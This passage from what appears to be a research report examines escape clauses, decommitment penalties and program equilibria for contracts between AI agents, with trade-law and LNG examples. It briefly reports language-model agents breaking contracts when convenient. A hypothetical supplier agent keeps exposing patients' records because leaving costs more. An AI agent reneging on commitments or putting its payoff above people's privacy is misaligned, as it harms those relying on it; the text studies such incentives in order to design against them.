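Bagwell and Staiger prove that a bar on reuse can make governments better off than the best single cap, but their proof assumes patient governments, evenly distributed pressure and an escape tariff only slightly above the ordinary cap. The bar works less well when emergencies come close together. An agent with a second urgent job during the five days must hand over an hour worth 10 or breach, and the agent in the example would breach because it expects only nine more days.

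An escape clause can require proof instead of payment, if the proof can be obtained. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) models an agreement in which a government may choose any tariff below a cap, but may exceed the cap only after a costly investigation has verified that it is under political pressure. A higher cap means fewer investigations but lets the government do more harm to its partners without explanation. The best cap is therefore lower when a selfish tariff would harm the partners more, or when verification costs less.

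The hospital could use the same arrangement, letting the supplier withhold any 5 of the 100 processors on a given night but requiring it to prove a fault before withholding more. If an idle processor does the hospital little harm, a larger allowance would save both sides from arguing about it, but the allowance should be close to zero if every scan is urgent.

Beshkar and Bond compare their theory with data on 416,156 combinations of country and product from 106 WTO members. In 54% of them, the country charged a tariff below its cap in 2007. But these products made up only 22% of imports by value, while products with tariffs at the cap made up 65%. Governments started safeguard investigations for only 0.39% of the combinations and adopted safeguards for 0.16%. As the theory predicts, caps were lower and safeguards more common where the importing country was a large enough buyer for its tariff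 to push down world prices, which shifts part of the tariff's burden onto foreigners.

### What governments do in practice

Governments have used safeguards much less than easier ways to restrict imports. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments invoked the safeguard clause of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, only 150 times from 1950 to 1994. Governments used its antidumping clause more than 2,000 times after 1970. Antidumping rules let a government tax imports it judges unfairly cheap, and it owes the exporters no compensation.

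This pattern fits the theory that parties use an escape clause less when it costs more, but it also shows that one clause's cost can't be set in isolation. A supplier's agent that finds the escape clause expensive could instead accuse the hospital of paying late, if that would let it stop work without paying anything.

When trade negotiators founded the WTO, they tried to make safeguards more attractive by delaying retaliation for three years and banning "voluntary" export restraints, deals in which an exporting country agreed to limit its own sales. Yet safeguards stayed unpopular (Bown 2002, *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?*), so compensation was evidently not the only deterrent.

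Pelc (2016), in *A Theory of the Design of Flexibility*, describes the task of an escape clause as giving governments temporary relief when they need it while preventing abuse. In Rosendorff and Milner's account, the main restraint on using safeguards is the exporters' right to compensation or retaliation. Pelc argues that the main existing explanation for the design of these clauses conflicts with the domestic reasons governments have for signing trade agreements. For example, a government that signs partly to resist its own lobbies gains little from a clause that a powerful lobby can push it to use despite the compensation or retaliation that would follow.

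Another restraint is that a government must show a real need. The conclusion of *Making and Bending International Rules*, the book that presents Pelc's theory, describes flexibility clauses as a way to identify valid necessity, such as an unforeseen surge of imports. The rules can make a government tell others about its hardship and its response, but they can do little to control what it does during the emergency. They therefore aim to stop emergency measures from continuing into normal times. In *The Evolving Design of Flexibility*, Pelc (2016) writes that safeguards differ from permanent exceptions because they respond to outside shocks that governments expect to pass, and because a government invokes them before anyone has challenged it.

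The two accounts overlap, because Rosendorff and Milner count the work of proving injury as part of the cost of escape. But a government with plenty of money and no good reason to escape could do so if it only had to pay a price, though not if it had to pass a test of necessity. The test works only if others can check the facts, which is easier for a rise in imports than for a rise in political pressure.

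A time limit doesn't guarantee a return to the original promise. The European Union had restricted steel imports under a safeguard since 2018, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *EU Steel Tariff Wall Doubles to 50%*. The safeguard ended on 30 June 2026, when it reached the WTO's eight-year limit, and the EU introduced a lasting quota system the next day. Shanghai Metals Market's *Twin Barriers Force a Trade Reset* (2026) reports that the new system cut the volume of duty-free steel by about 49%, to 18.35 million tonnes, and doubled the duty on anything above that to 50%.

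### Whether escape clauses lead to deeper promises

An escape clause could still increase cooperation if it persuades governments to promise more. Rosendorff and Milner argue that it also makes the first negotiation easier. The longer an agreement will last, the more reason each side has to fight hard over its terms. The option to escape later lowers the stakes.

Simply comparing countries with and without antidumping laws can't show whether flexibility promotes cooperation, because governments choose whether to have these laws. A government that already plans to open its markets may first pass an antidumping law, which would then look like the cause of the low tariffs that follow. Researchers can also observe WTO commitments only for countries that joined. *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (Kucik and Reinhardt, 2008) accounted for both problems in its statistical model and found that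 countries with an antidumping mechanism were significantly more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter tariff caps and charged lower tariffs.

This is the best evidence here that flexibility can deepen a commitment, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why countries adopt these laws. The evidence also concerns antidumping, which is easier to use than a safeguard and rests on a claim that the exporter behaved unfairly.

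Outside trade, escape clauses are less common. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) examined a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Only 19% had an escape clause, while 70% let a party withdraw. Just 13 agreements, about 6%, had no escape clause, withdrawal clause or end date. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's book, reports that over 80% of the economic agreements in the sample had an end date.

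Random sampling prevents a few famous treaties from dominating the results. It can't show how many negotiations failed because the parties couldn't agree on an escape clause, since a failed negotiation leaves no treaty to sample. The percentages also don't show that the clauses work, because governments include them in treaties where they expect trouble.

Arms control treaties often let a state withdraw but not suspend its duties temporarily. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over weapons than over trade. Another possible reason is that a short lapse in arms control can do damage that returning to the treaty doesn't repair. The same would apply to a promise to keep patients' records secret. The hospital could cope with a 30-day pause in a service, but if secrecy lapsed for 30 days, it couldn't undo any disclosures made in that time.

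### What AI agents would lack and what they could add

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, parties pay for an escape only because they want to keep cooperating. Governments can expect to deal with each other for decades, but an agent created for one task may never deal with its partner again. A deposit could give that agent a reason to honor the agreement anyway. In the machine swap, each agent could put 5 into escrow, losing 1.5 if it declares an escape and all 5 if it keeps its hour without declaring one. Then, even on the last day, an agent with an ordinary job would hand over its hour, and one with an urgent job would pay the 1.5. The escrow program must be able to check whether the agent handed over its hour, but not whether the job was urgent.

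Governments are few and easy to recognise, but a company that has abused an escape clause could launch a new agent under another name. A bar on using the clause again would therefore have to bind the company as well as the agent.

Public justification is harder to replace. A government's own authorities investigate its claim of injury, but foreign exporters can give evidence, everyone can read the report, and other governments can bring a dispute. A private deal between two agents lacks this outside scrutiny, so if the supplier investigated its own leak, the hospital would have little reason to trust the result. An independent inspector could look at the other customers' results without showing them to the hospital, much as WTO rules let parties submit confidential evidence with a public summary.

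Agents could verify claims faster than governments can. Logs could show within seconds which processors ran and when a job stopped, whereas a trade investigation requires notices and hearings. By Beshkar and Bond's reasoning, easier verification would let the hospital demand a lower limit on how many processors the supplier may withhold without explanation. But the supplier controls its own logs and could alter them. Logs also contain only what their designers chose to record, and the leak appeared in other customers' results, where nobody had thought to look.

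The WTO's 200-day emergency measure suggests a way to act while the evidence is uncertain. The supplier could stop the program on the night it finds the leak and put money for the missed service into escrow. If the inspector confirmed the leak, the money would go back to the supplier. Otherwise, it would go to the hospital. Records would stop leaking immediately, and the supplier would still pay for a false alarm.

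Software could also end a suspension on a fixed date, which might help language-model agents that lose track of their promises. Ye and Tan's contracts have no suspended state, so they would need one first.

### Shocks of a known kind

Although Rosendorff and Milner call their shocks "unanticipated" and mention changes in technology and politics as causes, they model every shock as a level of political pressure drawn from a distribution that both governments know. Bagwell and Staiger make the same assumption, and Beshkar and Bond also treat the shock as political pressure of varying strength. In all three models, therefore, governments know what kind of shock to expect but not how large it will be.

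A clause designed this way would still work after some surprises. If an urgent job in the machine swap turned out to be worth 1,000 instead of 10, the agent would still pay 1.5, keep its hour and return the next day. The agents didn't have to foresee the job, because the cost of escaping doesn't depend on the reason.

A change in how often urgent jobs occur is more serious. With a cost of 1.5, cooperation is worth paying for only if urgent jobs arrive on at most one day in three. If they arrive more often, an agent that knows the new rate would breach. The cost can also be far too low if an escape harms the partner unexpectedly. If the hour an agent keeps would have saved its partner 50, a payment of 1.5 gives the agent no reason to consider that loss.

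Suspending the supplier's duty wouldn't fix the hospital's leak, because the same processors would still expose patients' records when the duty resumes after 30 days. The suspension gives the two agents time to negotiate a move to isolated processors, but the hospital would be bargaining while nobody reads its scans.

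## Contracts that can be left for a fixed penalty

If the supplier can't make its processors safe, it may want to leave the contract for good. Contracts between automated agents traditionally couldn't be cancelled. Sandholm and Lesser (1996), in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*, proposed a contract that either side can leave by paying the other a decommitment penalty. Mitsubishi later used the idea in an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan.

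### Objections to listing contingencies

The usual alternative is a contingency contract, which states what each side owes after each possible event. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, give three reasons why this works badly for software agents:

- The principal often doesn't know every event that could matter. Even if it does, programming them all into an agent takes a lot of work and invites mistakes.
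- Events combine, so in the worst case the contract needs a separate term for every combination of broken machines, new tasks and deals with third parties.
- Sometimes only one side can see an event, and it may gain by lying. The contract then needs a method of checking that is affordable and that neither side can manipulate.

The leak in the hospital's contract raises all three problems.

### How the contract works

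A leveled commitment contract specifies a task, a price, a penalty for the buyer and a penalty for the seller. Either side can cancel the task and the price by paying its penalty. Penalties of zero would leave both sides free to leave, while very high ones would make the contract binding in practice. "Leveled" refers to the range between these extremes.

The contract doesn't mention any future events. When something changes, each agent compares what the deal is now worth to it with the penalty for leaving. An agent doesn't have to justify leaving, because the penalty is the same whatever the reason. An enforcer only has to establish whether the agent performed or paid the penalty.

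The right to leave also saves computation. An agent can accept a job on a rough estimate, calculate more carefully afterwards and leave if the job turns out to be bad. It can also offer the same work to several partners at once and withdraw from all but one. Unlike these contracts, an option usually gives only one side a choice, and that side pays for the option even if it never uses it.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that language-model agents often leave contingencies out of their contracts, so contracts that can be left for a fixed penalty would suit them. But these agents also break contracts when convenient, so something outside the agent, such as an escrow deposit, would have to guarantee that the penalty is paid.

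### An example with two outside offers

In Sandholm and Lesser's main example, a buyer needs one task done and a seller has time for only one task. Each will later receive an offer from someone else. The buyer's offer is equally likely to be any price from 0 to 100, and the seller's any price from 0 to 110. Both know these ranges, but each will see only its own offer.

Without a contract, the buyer expects to pay 50 and the seller expects to receive 55, so no binding price can suit both.

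Now suppose they agree on a price of 52.5, with a penalty for leaving of 30 for the buyer and 20 for the seller. After the outside offers arrive, the seller announces whether it is leaving, and then the buyer announces whether it is.

| | Seller receives | Buyer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Seller leaves | Its outside offer − 20 | Its outside price − 20 |
| Seller stays, buyer leaves | Its outside offer + 30 | Its outside price + 30 |
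| Both stay | 52.5 | 52.5 |

Backward induction starts with the buyer. If the seller has stayed, the buyer leaves when its outside price plus 30 is less than 52.5, that is, when the outside price is below 22.5. The chance of this is 22.5%.

Let *y* be the seller's outside offer. Leaving gives the seller *y* − 20. Staying gives it *y* + 30 with probability 0.225 and 52.5 with probability 0.775. It therefore leaves if

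*y* − 20 > 0.225(*y* + 30) + 0.775 × 52.5,

which is true when *y* is above about 87.0. The chance of this is about 21%.

The buyer's average cost is 30 if the seller leaves (50 paid elsewhere minus the penalty of 20) and about 50.0 if the seller stays, or about 45.8 overall. The seller averages 78.5 when it leaves and 57.2 when it stays, or about 61.7 overall. Both do better than they would with no contract.

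The gain comes from letting each side go elsewhere when another deal is much better. On average, the seller receives 15.9 more than the buyer pays, compared with 5 if they make no contract. Ideally, both would go elsewhere exactly when the seller's outside offer exceeded the buyer's outside price, which would raise the difference to about 20.2. The two penalties achieve most of that without either side revealing its offer.

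### Why the seller waits

A seller with an outside offer of 72.5 would have 52.5 left after paying its penalty of 20, the same amount it gets if both sides keep the contract. But if the seller stays, there is a 0.225 chance that the buyer leaves, and the seller then keeps its outside offer and collects a penalty of 30, for a total of 102.5. The expected value of staying is therefore 0.225 × 102.5 + 0.775 × 52.5, or about 63.8, compared with 52.5 for leaving.

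This waiting can hurt both sides. Suppose the seller has an outside offer of 80 and the buyer has an outside price of 40. Neither has reached its threshold for leaving, so both stay and the price is 52.5. If the seller had left, it would have received 60 and the buyer would have paid 20.

The rules for leaving affect how long agents wait. For a given contract and a given chance that the partner will leave, an agent waits longest if it must announce its decision first. It waits less if both announce at once and both pay when both leave, and least if both announce at once and neither pays when both leave. But Sandholm and Zhou (1999), in *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts*, found that all of these rules produce the same total expected payoff when the price and penalties are optimal for each rule and both agents are risk-neutral. Sandholm, Sikka and Norden (1999), in *Algorithms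 for Optimizing Leveled Commitment Contracts*, gave algorithms for calculating the thresholds for leaving and the best contract terms.

If no trusted third party collects the announcements, each agent has an incentive to announce its decision last. An agent that hears its partner leave can claim that it meant to stay, and collect the penalty. In Sandholm and Lesser's solution, both agents exchange encrypted decisions before either sends its key.

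### When the right to leave helps both sides

Sandholm and Lesser prove two main results for a pair of agents that care only about average payoffs, have statistically independent outside offers, and both know how likely each offer is. One is that in some cases, such as the example above, no binding contract suits both agents but a leveled commitment contract does.

The other theorem covers cases in which a binding contract may be possible. For any binding contract, some leveled commitment contract gives both sides a better expected result if at least one of these conditions holds:

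1. The seller's outside offer has an upper limit, and the buyer's outside price has some chance of being below the seller's average outside offer.
2. The buyer's outside price has a lower limit, and the seller's outside offer has some chance of being above the buyer's average outside price.

The proof uses a contract that only one side ever leaves. In the example, the price is 57, the buyer's penalty is 2, and the seller's penalty is so high that the seller always stays. The buyer leaves when its outside price is below 55. The seller then gets an average of 55 elsewhere plus the penalty of 2, so it expects 57 whether or not the buyer leaves. The buyer pays an average of 29.5, including the penalty, when it leaves, which happens 55% of the time, and 57 otherwise, so its expected cost is about 41.9.

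These results depend on the seller still having a good alternative when the buyer leaves. Sandholm and Lesser also consider a seller that must turn down an assured outside offer before the buyer knows its own alternatives. If the buyer later leaves, the seller has only a fallback. When that fallback is no better than the average price the buyer pays elsewhere after leaving, the right to leave can't improve on a binding contract, because a departure costs the seller, on average, at least as much as it saves the buyer. A hospital that turned away other suppliers in January could be in a similar position by May, as could a supplier that adapted a machine for a buyer that then left.

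### Choosing the penalty

The best penalty depends on offers that an outside designer knows little about. In An and Lesser's simulations in *Negotiation Over Decommitment Penalty*, buyers proposed a price and a penalty together, which sellers could accept or reject. Each buyer had a task it could do itself at a cost of 50 to 100, and each seller could do one for 0 to 50. Each side had 2 to 20 agents. The table compares this method with penalties set by a designer, using the average ratio of the agents' total costs to the lowest possible total, so lower is better.

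| Penalty | Short-sighted agents | Agents that look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated | 2.16 | 3.11 |
| Zero | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| 10 | 2.62 | 3.57 |
| 20 | 2.53 | 3.57 |
| 40 | 2.65 | 3.63 |
| 10% of the price | 3.36 | 3.57 |
| 30% of the price | 2.54 | 3.55 |

Negotiated penalties did best for both kinds of agent. With no penalty, agents left contracts four times as often as with a penalty of 10. Buyers that had secured a low price generally proposed a high penalty to keep the seller from leaving. An and Lesser programmed the short-sighted buyers to do this, but the buyers that looked ahead ended up doing the same by searching for the cheapest offer.

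The experiment doesn't show that agents will always negotiate the penalty that is best for everyone. In An and Lesser's theory, an agent with more bargaining power can insist on terms that raise its own payoff but lower the total. The simulated agents also left contracts only to take better offers, and none suffered a sudden fault. *Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents* (2000) reports other experiments, in which low but nonzero penalties worked best in every setting.

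*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026) also uses a fixed penalty. Its simulated learning agents promise each other to cut methane, and an agent that falls short loses the same amount of reward however large the shortfall. If an agent can't make the full cut it promised, the penalty gives it no reason to make a partial one.

### Penalties that rise over time

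One departure can cause others. If a seller leaves one buyer for another, the buyer it left may take a seller from a third buyer, and so on. Two agents might also endlessly leave a contract and sign an identical one.

In *Leveled commitment contracting among myopic individually rational agents*, Anderson and Sandholm (1998) found that agents can't endlessly sign and leave contracts if the penalty for leaving rises with a global clock. Penalties tied to a local clock don't guarantee this. A local clock restarts with each contract, so agents can keep leaving new contracts while the penalties are low, whereas a global clock raises the penalty even for new contracts as time passes.

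However, a rising penalty makes it more expensive to leave over a problem discovered late. If the supplier's penalty had started at 50,000 dollars in January and risen by 25,000 a month, leaving because of the leak would have cost 150,000 in May, even though the hospital had fewer months of service left to lose by then.

### Mistaken beliefs

So far, both agents have known how likely each outside offer was. Sandholm and Lesser also examine what happens when an agent is wrong about this. If only one side's future is uncertain, an agent with accurate beliefs gets the average result it expects, whatever its partner believes.

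In one of their examples, a seller can take a guaranteed offer of 55 today. If it signs with the buyer instead and the buyer leaves, it will receive only the penalty. The buyer's outside price will be between 0 and 100, but the seller wrongly believes it will be between 50 and 150. They agree on a price of 60 and a buyer's penalty of 10. The buyer will leave if it finds a price below 50. The seller thinks this can't happen, so it expects to receive 60. In fact, the buyer leaves half the time, and the seller receives an average of 35, which is 20 less than the offer it turned down. The buyer's expected cost falls from 50 to 47.5.

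When both futures are uncertain, one agent's mistake can also hurt its partner. In the earlier example, the price is 52.5 and the penalty for leaving is 30 for the buyer and 20 for the seller. Suppose the seller wrongly thinks the buyer's outside price will be between 0 and 50. It then puts the chance that the buyer will leave at 45% instead of 22.5%. As a result, the seller would leave only for an outside offer above about 113, which is more than it could ever receive, so it never leaves. The buyer therefore never collects the penalty of 20, and its expected cost rises from 45.8 to about 50.0.

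### Efficient breach

Contract law offers another way to set the penalty. In most legal systems, a party that fails to perform owes damages meant to leave its partner as well off financially as performance would have. According to the theory of efficient breach, this gives each party the right incentive, because it will leave only if it gains more than its partner loses.

Suppose the supplier is considering leaving at the end of May, with seven months left. The hospital gains 30,000 dollars a month from the original contract, so it would lose 210,000 if it couldn't find a replacement. With a penalty of 150,000, the supplier would leave for a customer who offered it an extra 180,000, although the two sides together would lose 30,000. With a penalty of 300,000, it would turn down a customer who offered an extra 250,000, although the two sides together would gain 40,000 if it left. With a penalty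 of 210,000, equal to the hospital's loss, the supplier would turn down the first offer and accept the second. Similarly, the penalty of 2 in Sandholm and Lesser's proof equals the seller's average loss when the buyer leaves.

In *Changing Circumstances and Leveled Commitment*, Ponka and Jennings tested this idea in a simulated market where an adverse event made an existing contract less valuable to one of its two agents. They compared full damages, which covered the partner's lost profit and its costs so far, with 100 rules that ignored the partner's loss, including constant penalties, rising penalties and a ban on leaving. When the buyer's loss from the event was between 0.2 and 0.7, on a scale where the best service was worth 1, full damages produced a higher total payoff than any of the 100 rules. The best rules gave similar results for the smallest events, when hardly anyone left, and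 for the largest, when everyone did.

A marketplace can't always observe a partner's loss, so Ponka and Jennings also tried estimates. One rule grouped contracts by price, quality and date, and charged the average loss for similar contracts in 1,000 earlier runs of the market. Even with fairly coarse groups, it did better than the rules that ignored losses. But an average of past losses may not be a good estimate of the loss after an event that has never happened before. The agents in this market also left a contract as soon as doing so was profitable, so the results don't cover the strategic waiting that Sandholm and Lesser describe.

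Courts also limit damages by not compensating unusually large losses that the breaching party couldn't have foreseen, as Ponka and Jennings explain. The injured party therefore bears some of the cost of unforeseen events even when a court awards damages.

### When the penalty left an event out

The 1996 paper recommended leveled commitment partly because agents can't write terms for events they don't anticipate. The theorems, however, concern what the 2001 paper calls "probabilistically known future events". The contract doesn't have to describe an event for an agent to leave because of it, but the two sides still have to choose the penalty based on the possibilities they know.

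In the case of the leak, the supplier would lose 20,000 dollars a month by staying under the old terms, or 140,000 by December. The penalty for leaving is 150,000, so the supplier would save 10,000 by continuing to run the program, which exposes patients' records. If the expected claims were 100,000 a month instead of 40,000, staying would cost the supplier 560,000, so it would leave. The hospital would then lose 210,000 and receive the 150,000 penalty.

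A higher penalty would protect the hospital better, but it would also give the supplier more reason to continue. A penalty based only on the hospital's loss does not account for the patients. The agents would still have to renegotiate to move the program to isolated processors, as they would with a suspension.

An unforeseen event does less damage to this mechanism if it affects only the agent that wants to leave. That agent knows its new costs when it decides, so a penalty equal to its partner's loss still gives it the right incentive. If the event also changes the partner's loss, the penalty is wrong. Sandholm and Lesser's model excludes shocks that affect both sides together, because the outside offers in it are independent. Suppose a shortage pushes both outside offers in their example to 300. The seller leaves, pays the penalty of 20 and keeps 280. The buyer pays a net 280 for a task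 that should have cost 52.5. The buyer has lost 227.5 to the seller, and the two sides have gained nothing jointly.

In 2017, the energy companies Eni and Gunvor signed contracts to sell liquefied natural gas to a Pakistani state-owned importer at a price linked to oil. A supplier that failed to deliver a cargo owed 30% of the cargo's price, which worked much like a decommitment penalty. The importer, however, had to pay the full price of a cargo it didn't take, according to The News' *Pakistan issues emergency tenders for two spot LNG cargoes for March*.

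Gunvor's contract set the price per unit at about 11.6% of the price of a barrel of oil. With oil at 100 dollars, the contract price is 11.60 dollars and the penalty is about 3.50. S&P Global's *Gunvor backs out of LNG deliveries to Pakistan for April-June deliveries* (2022) reports that the lowest bids to supply replacement gas in March 2022 were around 34 dollars. At those prices, a supplier that sold a cargo elsewhere would gain almost 19 dollars per unit after paying the penalty. Pakistan would pay over 22 dollars more per unit for a replacement and receive 3.50 in compensation.

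Both suppliers missed deliveries. Bloomberg's *Italian Oil Giant Earned $550 Million Reneging on Pakistan LNG, Nonprofit Says* (2023) reports that the penalty made it profitable for suppliers to cancel shipments legally, and that the missing gas made widespread blackouts worse. The $550 million in that title is an estimate from an investigation by two nonprofit groups, published as SourceMaterial's *Eni chased 'profits at any cost' to fuel Pakistan energy crisis* (2023). Eni called the claim that it had profited "false and unfounded" and said that disruptions beyond its control had caused every missed delivery. The case therefore doesn't establish why Eni failed to deliver, but it shows how a price shock can make a penalty far too small. The surprise was the size of the price increase, since everyone knew in 2017 that gas prices could rise.

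A supplier may also try to avoid the penalty. A Pakistani official told S&P Global that Gunvor had always claimed force majeure, a legal excuse for events outside a party's control. The official said Pakistan intended to challenge that claim, which would put the cause of the missed deliveries back in dispute. *Designing Electronic Markets for Defeasible-based Contractual Agents* (2013) identifies a practical weakness of leveled commitment in that an agent can use legal doctrines to escape a penalty that has no basis in legal theory.

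The contract could instead fix a formula for calculating the penalty after the event. Sandholm and Lesser describe a US government auction of radio frequencies in which bidders could withdraw their bids but had to pay the difference if the item then sold for less. A similar rule would have made gas suppliers pay the whole extra cost of a replacement cargo, which would have removed the profit from selling Pakistan's gas elsewhere at the same price. But a bidder under this rule doesn't know the penalty when it decides whether to withdraw, and a supplier whose plant had really failed would owe the same unlimited penalty.

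## Programs that read each other and renegotiate

A penalty for leaving an agreement works only if someone can enforce it. Two AI agents might not need an enforcer if each could read the other's program before acting. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. The submitted programs form a program equilibrium if no player would gain by submitting a different one. Some of these programs can also detect a bad outcome before it happens and agree on a better one.

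### Cooperating with an exact copy

In 1984, Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In the machine swap described at the start, two such programs hand over their hours, and each agent gets 2. If one agent submits a different program, the other program keeps its hour, and the agent that switched gets at most 1. Neither agent gains by changing its program, even without a court or deposit to enforce the swap.

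Moshe Tennenholtz named the idea in 2004 and proved a general theorem, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates. Programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by acting independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the swap, that minimum is 1, because an agent can always keep its own hour. Many bargains meet this condition, including one in which A always hands over its hour and B does so half the time, giving A 1 and B 2.5 on average. The theorem doesn't determine which bargain the agents will reach.

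Exact matching is also brittle. As Cooper and colleagues point out, two programs that differ slightly will defect against each other even if their programmers had the same idea. An extra space would be enough. This makes maintenance risky, because an agent that fixes a bug in its own program no longer matches its partner's.

### Running the partner's program

A program could instead run its partner's code and copy the result. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so in 2019 Caspar Oesterheld gave the program a small probability ε of cooperating without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates its partner and copies the simulated move. When two of these programs meet, A simulates B, which simulates A, and so on until one of them cooperates without simulating the other. Every program further up the chain copies that move, so both agents hand over their hours. If ε is 5%,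 the chain contains 19 simulations on average. A partner that always keeps its hour gets 3 with 5% probability and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.1, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

This method works on programs that nobody can interpret, and it treats two programs alike if they behave alike. With three agents, each would have to simulate two others, so each simulation would start 1.9 new ones on average, and the process might never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same list of random numbers, which limits how deep the simulations can go. Programs that share such a list can sustain any payoffs that give each player more than its minimum. Cooper and colleagues also prove that, without a shared list, simulation can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

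### Proving what the partner will do

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a more cautious program called DUPOC, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches every possible proof up to *k* characters long and cooperates only if one of them shows that its partner will cooperate with it. If the proof system proves only true statements, no partner can exploit DUPOC.

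Two DUPOCs cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it had a short proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both programs cooperate, and both searches succeed.

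The same logic can make a trusting program defect. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its partner will defect. Two CUPODs defect against each other, because "both programs defect" is now the statement that makes itself true. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, which Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and turns any proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement, so the two programs must make opposite moves. DUPOC can't be exploited, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues checked this and their other results with the proof checker Lean.

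Proofs about a short program are possible in principle, but Cooper and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove much about the output of a large neural network. Even short programs have been hard to analyse in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which programs received each other's code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it, and the organisers of a later tournament supplied a safe way to simulate opponents instead.

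### How readable programs can clash

Programs that read each other perfectly can still fail to agree. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) give the example of two AI assistants choosing a meeting time for their principals, who meet only if both assistants choose the same slot. In each pair of payoffs, assistant 1's comes first.

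| | Assistant 2: slot 1 | Assistant 2: slot 2 | Assistant 2: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant 1: slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Assistant 1: slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Assistant 1: slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Assistant 2 could submit a stubborn program that always chooses slot 2. It could also submit a flexible one that chooses slot 1 if the other program's code is exactly "always slot 1", and slot 2 otherwise. The flexible program still gets slot 2 when the other program is willing to switch to it, and avoids a clash when the other program always chooses slot 1.

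Suppose assistant 1 thinks it will face the flexible program with probability *r* and the stubborn one otherwise. Submitting "always slot 1" is worth 3*r* on average and accepting slot 2 is worth 1, so it should insist on slot 1 if *r* is above one-third. If assistant 2 reasons the same way about slot 2, both insist, the principals never meet, and each side gets 0. Reading code doesn't prevent this, because each assistant must choose its program before it sees the other's.

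### A program that renegotiates

To avoid such clashes, DiGiovanni and colleagues add a second stage to each program. A renegotiation program contains an ordinary default program, such as "always slot 1", and a renegotiation function. This function replaces some outcomes with Pareto improvements and never makes either side worse off. Assistant 1's program runs as follows:

1. Check whether assistant 2's program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, run the default program against it and stop.
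2. Work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Apply both assistants' renegotiation functions to that outcome.
4. If the two functions give the same result, play assistant 1's part in it.
5. If they give different results, play assistant 1's part in the default outcome.

Suppose each side's default program always picks that side's favourite slot, and both functions replace any clash with slot 3. Step 2 finds a clash worth 0 to each side, step 3 replaces it with slot 3, and each side gets 1. Nobody has broken a promise, because the programs revise the outcome before either of them acts.

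DiGiovanni and colleagues show that being willing to renegotiate doesn't weaken an assistant's position, assuming that partners don't punish this willingness. That means they treat a renegotiation program exactly as they would treat its default program. If the partner doesn't renegotiate, or favours a different improvement, the assistant gets the default outcome, as it would have anyway. If the partner favours the same improvement, the assistant does at least as well as it would have by default.

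This argument compares two programs with the same default, but renegotiation can also change which default an assistant prefers. If a clash now leads to slot 3, insisting on slot 1 is worth 3*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + 2*r*, which is more than 1 for any positive *r*. Assistant 1 will therefore insist even if it thinks assistant 2 is almost certainly stubborn. Without renegotiation, assistant 1 would have accepted slot 2, giving assistant 2 a payoff of 3. Assistant 2 now gets only 1, so it has a reason to refuse to renegotiate with partners that insist. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* likewise warns that AI systems or the people overseeing them might lock in commitments that rule out such improvements, or weaken other parties' incentives to accept them.

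### Announcing a set of acceptable outcomes

Another weakness of the program's first version is that the two functions must pick exactly the same improvement, so the assistants could fail to agree on how to renegotiate just as they failed to agree on the slot. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' second version, each program specifies a set of outcomes it would accept in place of the default. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome there Pareto-improves on. Otherwise, the default stands.

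Suppose that after a clash, assistant 1 would accept slot 1 or slot 3. If assistant 2 would accept slot 2 or slot 3, they meet in slot 3. If assistant 2 would accept any slot, the overlap contains slots 1 and 3. The rule then picks slot 1, which is better than slot 3 for assistant 1 and no worse for assistant 2, so assistant 1 loses nothing in this case by being willing to accept slot 3.

Adding slot 3 to its set could leave assistant 1 worse off against a different partner. Suppose assistant 2 would accept either slot 3 or a lottery with an even chance of slot 1 and no meeting. The lottery is worth 1.5 to assistant 1 and 0.5 to assistant 2. If assistant 1 accepts only slot 1 or the lottery, it gets 1.5. If it also accepts slot 3, the selection rule might pick that slot, which is worth 1 to assistant 1. To avoid this loss, each program's set can depend on the other's program, so that assistant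 1 offers slot 3 only to partners against which it would otherwise do worse.

The assistants must also use the same selection rule. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that choosing the rule isn't another bargaining problem, because the assistants can adjust their sets to reach the same outcomes under any rule. They only need to agree on one, as they do with a programming language.

### The least that each side should accept

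Call an outcome efficient if no Pareto improvement on it exists. The Pareto meet minimum gives each player its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes. If *E* is the set of efficient outcomes and *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the payoffs, it is

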